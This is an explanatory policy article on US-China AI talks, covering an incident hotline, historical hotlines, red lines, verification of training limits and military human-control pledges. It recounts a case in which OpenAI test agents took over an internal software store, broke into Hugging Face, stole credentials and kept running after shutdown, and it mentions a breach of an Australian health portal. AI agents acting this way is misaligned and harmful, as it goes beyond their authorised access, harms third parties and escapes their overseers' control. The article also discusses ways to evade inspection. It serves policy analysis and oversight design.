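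Talks may also serve the United States' own security. Chow reported that Jeannette Chu, the former diplomat who values the talks as a way to learn about Chinese AI, called them "self-preservation". They probably add little to what Americans know about Chinese models, because Chinese developers publish many of them and CAISI can test those without asking. Meetings could reveal more about what Chinese officials fear and how they would react in a crisis. China may have more to learn about technology, because the best American models are closed and sometimes secret, so American negotiators will want to be careful about what they show.

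Another hope is that regular contact will build habits that last through disputes. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that even a modest agreement could provide a foundation for later cooperation. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, made a similar argument about farm trade. He thought the two governments might advance it first because it is easier than AI or chips and could build trust (quoted in Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

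Past experience is not encouraging. The Geneva channel produced one meeting. China suspended its nuclear arms control talks with Washington in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, just when habits of contact should have helped. The Shenzhen meeting, by contrast, went ahead despite a severe new restriction on chips. But the two presidents had several other reasons to meet, including tariffs, and a meeting of technical officials might be easier to cancel.

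### Reasons for doubt

Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, is sceptical of ambitious agreements but not of holding talks. He thought the September results might be close to the most the two governments could agree on.

Harsher critics fear that talks give a rival time. A government that wants a summit to succeed may postpone measures that would spoil it, and a country six or seven months behind can use the delay to stockpile chips. The suspension of the blacklist rule after Busan shows that this can happen in trade negotiations. The AI talks have not had that effect so far. In the two months after Xi's visit to Washington, the Trump administration told civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI and restricted the renting of chips abroad. If the suspicions about Megaspeed are correct, the delay in its case did help Chinese buyers, but the reports blame the Commerce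 Department for that delay, not the dialogue.

The second fear is that Washington will trade chips for safety promises. China could abandon those promises, or comply in name only, after receiving chips that the United States could not take back. The United States has refused such a trade under both presidents. But the danger is greater now than in 2024, because the officials who run the AI dialogue also negotiate tariffs and rare earths, and they may be tempted to combine these issues in one deal.

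China may also want American chips less than the critics assume. According to TechRadar, Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chip industry, though he thought they were probably many years behind. If so, Washington could get little in return for offering the H200. But the rule on overseas data centres affects chips that Chinese companies were already renting, and Beijing's angry response suggests the companies still value those.

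Finally, talks can substitute for action. A president who has promised joint guardrails with Xi can tell voters he is dealing with the problem, even if no guardrails exist. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and says this "can't wait until 2027". But Trump refused to slow the industry down well before he talked about guardrails, so there is little reason to think he would have accepted a strict law without the dialogue.

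Talks might encourage domestic rules. Paul Triolo points out that each government must first make its own companies report incidents, so a working incident channel would require new obligations at home. China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours since November 2025, and California has required the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026. Both requirements predate the incident channel, and neither was designed for it.

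### Have the talks changed anyone's behaviour?

Another meeting is poor evidence that the talks are working, since governments can meet for years without doing anything differently. Better evidence would be a step that one government had not already planned and that put it at a disadvantage, such as warning the other about an escaped AI agent before the press found out, or delaying a model's release because the other country's tests had found a danger. Changed military orders would also count, if outsiders could see them.

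No public evidence of this kind exists. Four developments come closest, and each has another explanation.

| Development | Possible effect of the talks | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The Lima sentence on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | China accepted it after months of American diplomacy | Both countries already kept humans in control |
| China's safety framework, September 2024 | It listed loss of control four months after Geneva | It built on a Chinese initiative from before the first talks |
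| The incident channel, September 2026 | Both governments published the agreement | Neither has announced that it works |
| Trump's support for guardrails, November 2026 | He announced it after meeting Xi | Technology outages at home had also alarmed him |

Secrecy makes it harder to tell whether the talks reduce risk. If Washington had quietly warned Beijing about a dangerous flaw and Beijing had fixed it, both might prefer to say nothing, so the lack of public evidence is only moderately strong evidence that nothing happened. The benefit of preventing even one crisis would also far outweigh the effort of holding talks, so they could be worth holding even if they rarely achieve anything. This argument holds only if neither government gives up a useful precaution to keep the talks going.

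Military AI may provide the clearest test of whether the talks reduce risk. If Trump and Xi did agree to keep humans involved in major operations, the United States could write that limit into the rules of its new Autonomous Warfare Command, and China could publish a similar order. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgement and accountability in the American armed forces. That was five months before the Shenzhen meeting, so it would be hard to credit the talks if Congress passed them.

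## What could the two governments commit to without trusting each other?

A government can rely on a rival's promise without trusting the rival if keeping the promise serves the rival's interest, or if the government could detect a breach in time to respond. Warnings about AI accidents mostly serve the sender's interest, since neither Washington nor Beijing wants to fight over a mistake. But each side could gain by secretly breaking limits on training, so neither would accept such limits without a way to check that the other was complying.

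### From a company's alarm to a warning abroad

The incident channel of September 2026 depends on several people acting in turn. Staff at an AI company must notice that a model has done something dangerous and tell their own government. An official must then compare the report with an agreed threshold and decide whether to warn the other country. After a warning, the government that sent it must make sure the company has stopped the model, while the other government must protect likely victims and avoid mistaking the accident for an attack.

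At present, news of a serious AI incident might never reach the right official. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including theft of model weights and loss of control, and New York's RAISE Act will give them about 72 hours to report. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, cites these laws and China's demands for rapid reporting as a sign that the two countries are converging. But the American reports go to state governments, which have no channel for passing them to Beijing.

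California's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. It covers a loss of control only if someone is killed or injured. It can also cover a model deceiving its developer, but not in a test designed to bring out such behaviour. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test and hurt nobody, so the company may not have had to report it even in California. China's rule on cybersecurity incidents requires faster reporting, but it is aimed at whoever runs the affected network. It is less clear that a Chinese developer would have to tell Beijing if its agent broke into someone else's network.

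The official who receives a report has no threshold to compare it with. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks one likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country, VOA reported. Kyle Chan expects the threshold to be serious physical or economic harm. The Hugging Face intrusion would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

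A low threshold could produce many messages, given that three American developers disclosed break-ins by their models in 2026, while a high one delays the warning until people have already been harmed. The governments could use two levels instead, sending routine technical notices about any break-in abroad and calling urgently about serious harm. Melanie Sisson of Brookings thinks both leaders should quickly hear about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

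In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff for it, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions.

### If the agents had broken into a Chinese company

The Hugging Face intrusion shows how slowly the facts can emerge even when both companies are American and on good terms. The table follows the timeline in OpenAI's August technical report.

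| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Staff trace an alarm to agents misusing an internal software store, but let the test continue | Not yet involved |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of the store, and shut it down; tests resume two days later | Not yet involved |
| 11–13 July | Unaware of the intrusion | Agents break in |
| 16–17 July | Asks, as a customer, whether its own data is safe | Announces the attack |
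| 19–20 July | Another alarm leads staff to stolen Hugging Face credentials | Confirms that the evidence matches |
| 21 July | Tells the public | Says it believes OpenAI had no malicious intent |

Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It stopped the attack with help from a Chinese open-weight model, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites The Wall Street Journal.

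Suppose the agents had instead attacked ModelScope, a similar repository run by the Chinese company Alibaba. Under China's reporting rule, Beijing could have known within hours. In the actual attack, the agents stored stolen material in an account at an outside company and relayed commands through an application on Modal, an American cloud platform. Chinese investigators would therefore have found traffic passing through American services, and no American company would have claimed responsibility for it.

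If Beijing had used the channel on 14 July to ask whether the attack was American, Washington could only have said that it did not know, because OpenAI itself did not make the connection until six days later. Beijing would have struggled to tell whether that answer was honest, so the channel might have made it more suspicious at first. The case also suggests that the victim's government may learn of an incident before the government of the country it came from. The channel therefore has to carry questions as well as warnings, and officials must be able to reply "we are checking" without seeming evasive.

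By 20 July, Washington could have sent a useful message explaining that a company's agents had broken in while trying to solve a test, that no government had ordered this, and which accounts and stolen passwords the agents had used. Washington could not yet have said that the danger was over, because OpenAI reported shutting down the last workloads from that family of models on 23 July and found one more version still running on 29 July.

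The message would also have needed corrections. Hugging Face first reported access to limited internal datasets and service credentials. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company published a detailed reconstruction on 27 July and corrected its account of the outside parties on 30 July. Officials who wait for a final account will send their warning weeks late.

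A full explanation would have revealed that OpenAI had an unreleased model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its leading models, and had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. CyberScoop quotes these details from OpenAI's report. The explanation would also have identified previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, a program that many companies use to store software. China could have used those flaws against other American companies if Artifactory's maker had not yet fixed them. Washington could have left out both the model and the flaws and still given the victim what it needed.

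Beijing would still have had to decide whether to believe the message, because a government that had ordered the attack could also blame an escaped agent. The two companies solved a similar problem by comparing evidence. OpenAI had found credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced, and Hugging Face had seen one of OpenAI's server names in its own investigation. Governments could exchange similar details. Handing over stolen passwords is also more convincing than an apology, because a spy who wanted to keep access would not reveal them.

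Outside confirmation would have taken longer. On 24 July, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that neither company had disclosed the exact date of the attack. The research groups METR and Redwood Research later published a 91-page review, but OpenAI had asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). So Chinese officials who wanted to know why nobody stopped the test in June would have had to rely largely on OpenAI.

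The channel is weakest when the victim hasn't noticed the breach. A company that finds its agent inside a foreign network may prefer to remove it quietly, and its government may prefer not to ask. VOA reports one cross-border case, in which Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Many such breaches would come to light only if domestic law required companies to report them and penalized those that didn't.

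### Earlier hotlines

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compared the new channel in its headline to a nuclear hotline. The original hotline linked Washington and Moscow from August 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the previous year, the Americans took about 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. The two countries installed teleprinters instead of telephones because written messages gave translators time and left less room for misunderstanding. Operators tested the line around the clock.

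The line proved useful during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the American planes heading for the area were going to help the ship. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought that the United States was entering the war.

The columnist in The Tribune argues that the 1963 hotline worked because both sides understood what a nuclear incident looked like, whereas nobody has defined an AI incident. This is largely right, but the original agreement set no threshold either. It provided the line for emergencies and left leaders to decide what counted as one. Only eight years later did the United States and the Soviet Union promise to tell each other at once about any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Washington and Beijing could likewise open a basic channel now and define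 its triggers as they learn, though it would help only if both sides answered it.

The United States and China have had trouble communicating in a crisis. In 1998 they agreed to set up a hotline between their presidents. On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on the island. American diplomats tried for roughly half a day to reach someone in Beijing who would talk to them, and China held the 24 crew members for 11 days.

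The two militaries set up their own telephone link in 2008. In 2021, Kurt Campbell, President Biden's chief adviser on Asia, complained that a hotline to China had rung in an empty room for hours. The military link did not help in February 2023, when China refused a call about the balloon the United States had shot down. China's defence ministry said shooting it down had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

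Chinese officials are often reluctant to speak in a crisis before the Communist Party's leaders have settled a position, and refusing a call is also a way to protest, so better telephones would not have solved the problem. Some Chinese experts compare crisis hotlines to seat belts that encourage people to drive too fast, because a hotline makes it safer for American ships and planes to operate near China. Beijing could have the same worry about AI if it thought the incident channel let American companies take bigger risks.

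An AI channel might do better if technical staff ran it and could send facts without waiting for their leaders. Regular test messages and minor notices would make the channel routine, so using it would not look like a concession. China set a modest precedent in September 2024, when it notified the United States before testing a long-range missile over the Pacific. The notice required little of China and made a misunderstanding less likely.

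### Shared definitions and tests

Beyond warnings, the easiest commitments are those that require the governments to reveal the least. They would reveal almost nothing by agreeing on what "incident" and "loss of control" mean, and private experts have already done some of that work. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held unofficial talks on AI and national security since 2019, and the participants have published a glossary of AI terms. The glossary isn't binding, but officials could borrow from it.

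Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in New York to expect an exchange of testing methods, The Straits Times reported. Such an exchange reveals somewhat more, because a government's tests show what it fears and how well it can measure it. If testers share the questions, developers can train a model to pass. Questions about making a pathogen may also be dangerous to publish. But the two sides could safely discuss how many attempts to give a model, what tools to allow it and how to report the results.

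*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) examines whether joint safety research would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. It finds that research on verification and on shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation. Rivals have a reason to work on verification together, because a method is useful to either side only if both have examined it and neither can secretly defeat it.

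Open-weight models would be a convenient place to start. American and Chinese government testers could each run the same test on a model that both can download, then compare scores, without revealing anything secret about a model. Any difference in scores would come from the testing, and the two teams would need to understand such differences before they could agree on what score counts as dangerous.

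### Red lines and when to brake

A red line is a limit that no developer may let a model cross. The best-known set comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, unofficial meetings of Chinese and Western scientists that began in 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, a leading Chinese computer scientist, proposed five. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without people's explicit approval and help
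- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could cross any of the other lines

The two governments could sign this list without showing each other anything. But they would have to test their best models to keep to it, and share at least the results to reassure each other. The rival would learn from a failed test how capable the model was.

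Read strictly, the scientists' line on cyberattacks may also already forbid existing models. It covers what a system is able to do, not just what it does, and since July 2026 it has been hard to deny that some models can break into companies on their own. Whether they could cause "serious" losses depends on the target. Governments that want a line both can keep might instead specify what a developer must do when a model comes close to that ability, such as isolating it.

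At their later meeting in Venice, the scientists called for national authorities that could detect and respond to AI incidents, which is close to what the incident channel needs. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* proposes setting early-warning thresholds below the red lines. Models under a threshold would need only limited testing. For a model above it, the developer would have to present a safety case, a detailed argument backed by evidence that the chance of serious harm is low.

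Wagman's pact uses a similar idea. The two governments would choose, in advance, warning signs of catastrophes neither wants. If the signs showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, developers would slow or pause specified work before reaching it. She considers this more realistic than negotiating a permanent limit on the pace of AI development.

Her possible signs include rapid growth in the research AI does on its own, more skilful attempts to manipulate tests, sharp progress towards biological or cyber capabilities, and unusual increases in computing. Outsiders could detect a large enough increase in computing, but the other signs appear mainly inside companies, so the pact would depend on evaluators both governments trusted.

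The brakes would also affect the United States first, because its models are about six months ahead. Washington might accept this if China had to stop at the same point, since China could then catch up but not overtake. Without a reliable check on Chinese developers, the United States would have to give up its lead without knowing whether they would stop too.

Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, but she wants cheating to be detectable and damaging enough to the cheater that a self-interested government would comply. Her background is in fighting money laundering, and she chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force. Expert teams review how well each member of the task force enforces its rules, and both the United States and China have gone through these reviews. In May, Wagman (2026) had urged governments to consult both the engineers who built the systems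 and people experienced in coordinating parties that distrust one another.

### What would inspectors need to check?

A limit on training requires the most openness, because each side has to show where its chips are and what they are doing. A dispute over inspections ruined a proposed ban on all nuclear tests in the early 1960s. Khrushchev offered up to three inspections a year, and the United States wanted at least seven. The two sides settled for the partial ban of 1963, which covered only tests they could detect from outside. Satellites can spot a large AI data centre, but they can't show what the chips inside are doing.

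*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes what a full verification system would involve. The working paper is based on the literature and 18 expert interviews, and had not been formally peer reviewed. It covers only work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months.

Under the scheme, companies declare which large groups of chips they own and how they use them. Inspectors then have to establish that the companies did the work they declared, that this work obeyed the rules, that the declared chips did no other large jobs, and that nobody has a large hidden data centre. A cheat needs to defeat only one of these checks, so the system is about as strong as the weakest check.

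The declarations would include model weights, data and code, which no company would show a rival. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest testing them inside a closed group of computers. The inspecting side would supply and guard the machines, while the inspected side would control everything that left the room, which could be as little as "pass" or "fail". Britain's AISI has tried confidential testing on a small scale with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, but both were willing partners.

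The table draws on the assessment by Baker and colleagues.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from factory to disposal | Large numbers of chips going to a hidden site | Small batches and chips already lost | Possible for new chips; hard for old ones |
| Security features inside chips | Which code and data a chip used | Activity on chips that someone has hacked | Some exist, but probably not secure enough |
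| Taps on data passing between chips | Work that does not match the declaration | Activity at undeclared sites | Needs development |
| Power meters and other sensors | Extra work on declared chips | What the extra work was | Needs development |
| Repeating samples of the training | False claims about how a developer made a model | Records faked to pass the test | Research stage |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Any kind of violation | Secrets kept by a small, loyal group or by good liars | Ready soonest |
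| Spying | Any kind of violation, including hidden sites | Unknown | Already in use |

### Counting chips and watching data centres

The other technical checks depend on counting chips, because a meter on a declared data centre can't detect an undeclared one. Inspectors could track random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. But the United States has already lost track of the many chips smuggled into China. Beijing would have to declare them, and would probably want an amnesty first because American law forbade their sale.

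A hidden site can also be small. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 chips in a little under two months. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, those chips would draw roughly three megawatts, no more than a large hospital. Frontier training in 2026 takes far more power, so it is harder to hide.

Power meters at a declared site can help reveal undeclared computing. If a company says its chips spent a month training a permitted model, but they drew more electricity than that job needed or the job took suspiciously long, the company may have been doing something else as well. Taps on the network cables could sample the data passing between chips to check more precisely whether it fits the declared work. Inspectors could also rerun random segments of the training on computers they trust to see whether they get roughly the same results.

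Each side would worry that the other's taps and meters were spying devices. Baker and colleagues propose that both countries use identical, simple designs that both have examined, take random samples apart to check for added parts, and keep the devices off the internet. The researchers believe this could work, but nobody has yet built such a system and let a hostile government attack it.

Features inside the chips would give the clearest view, because the chip itself could sign a record of what it ran, but they are also the hardest to trust. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 flaws in security technologies of this kind from Intel and AMD, another American chipmaker. Fixing some hardware flaws would require replacing the chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

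China has political objections too. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in the H20 chip, after American politicians had proposed building location tracking into exported chips. Beijing is unlikely to accept American chips as a way to monitor Chinese companies. It is more likely to accept devices that both sides design together and attach from outside.

### People who might talk

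Whistleblower programmes need little new technology. Training a frontier model takes many engineers and technicians, and any of them might report a violation. Inspectors could also interview staff separately and look for contradictions. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well either method would work. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on whether those people can lie without getting caught.

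The programmes would be harder to run in China, where someone who told foreign inspectors about a state project could face espionage charges. American employees with access to classified work would also risk prison. The treaty would have to permit narrow, confidential reports, and even then an engineer might not trust the protection. A government can use spies without the other side's permission, but it can rarely publish their evidence without exposing the source.

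### How good is good enough?

Several weak detection methods can be useful in combination. Suppose inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a violation in a declared data centre but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden one. A government that wanted to cheat would choose the hidden site, so the chance of detection is 20%. If whistleblowers had an independent 30% chance of exposing it, the chance of escaping both would be 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the chance of detection would rise to 44%.

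Whether that is enough depends on what happens to a country that cheats. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a country got 3 from mutual restraint, 4 from racing alone and 1 if both raced. If the rival starts racing as soon as it detects cheating, the cheat can expect 4 − 3*d*, where *d* is the chance of detection. Cheating is then better than mutual restraint only if the chance of detection is below one in three. The cheat can expect 3.4 if that chance is 20%, but only about 2.7 if it is 44%. This supports Wagman's claim that a pact can work without perfect verification, but only if cheating is detected before the cheat builds a decisively stronger system, because it would keep that advantage after being caught.

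A suspicious reading on a power meter also doesn't prove a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest responding in stages, starting with a request for clarification and moving on to a focused investigation, tighter monitoring, a temporary pause at the data centre and partial penalties. They also expect violations to become easier as chips and training methods improve. In their view, verification could help monitor the newest capabilities while people prepared defences, but it could not indefinitely prevent other developers from reaching those capabilities.

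Limits checked in these ways would not cover everything dangerous. Someone who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model may need only a few chips. A limit on training compute could also miss dangerous models even if inspectors verified it perfectly, because the amount of computing used in training is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

### Checking that a human decided

From Shenzhen, Bessent reported a promise to keep a human involved in major military operations. Checking whether that promise is kept would be much harder than monitoring a data centre.

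A rival would learn very little from inspecting the weapons. The same drone could need human permission to fire in one software setting and fire by itself in another, and its operators might change the setting in seconds. A rival could look at published orders instead. An American directive already requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Such orders have some value because they affect how soldiers train, but no army will let its rival watch whether soldiers follow them in combat.

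Records could help after an incident. In 2013 the arms control researchers Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested that states keep sealed evidence of human control over each attack. An army could compute a short code from the record and give only the code to the other side. If the two later disputed a strike, the army could open the record and its rival could check it against the code, which would no longer match if the record had been altered. A match would show that nobody edited the record after the code was handed over, but not that the army recorded events honestly.

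Even an accurate record might show only that an officer pressed "approve" two seconds after a machine recommended an attack. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warned that, without clear rules on which decisions people must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations, VOA reported. He also said there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or prolong a war. American and Chinese officers could work through hypothetical crises together without revealing how their real systems operate.

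They could also choose rules that each side can check by watching the other's behaviour. For example, each navy could promise to keep its unmanned boats a set distance from the other's ships. Checking this would not require access to the boats' software, because any captain with radar would notice a breach. The two militaries have had a memorandum on safe encounters between ships and aircraft since 2014, and could add rules for unmanned ones.
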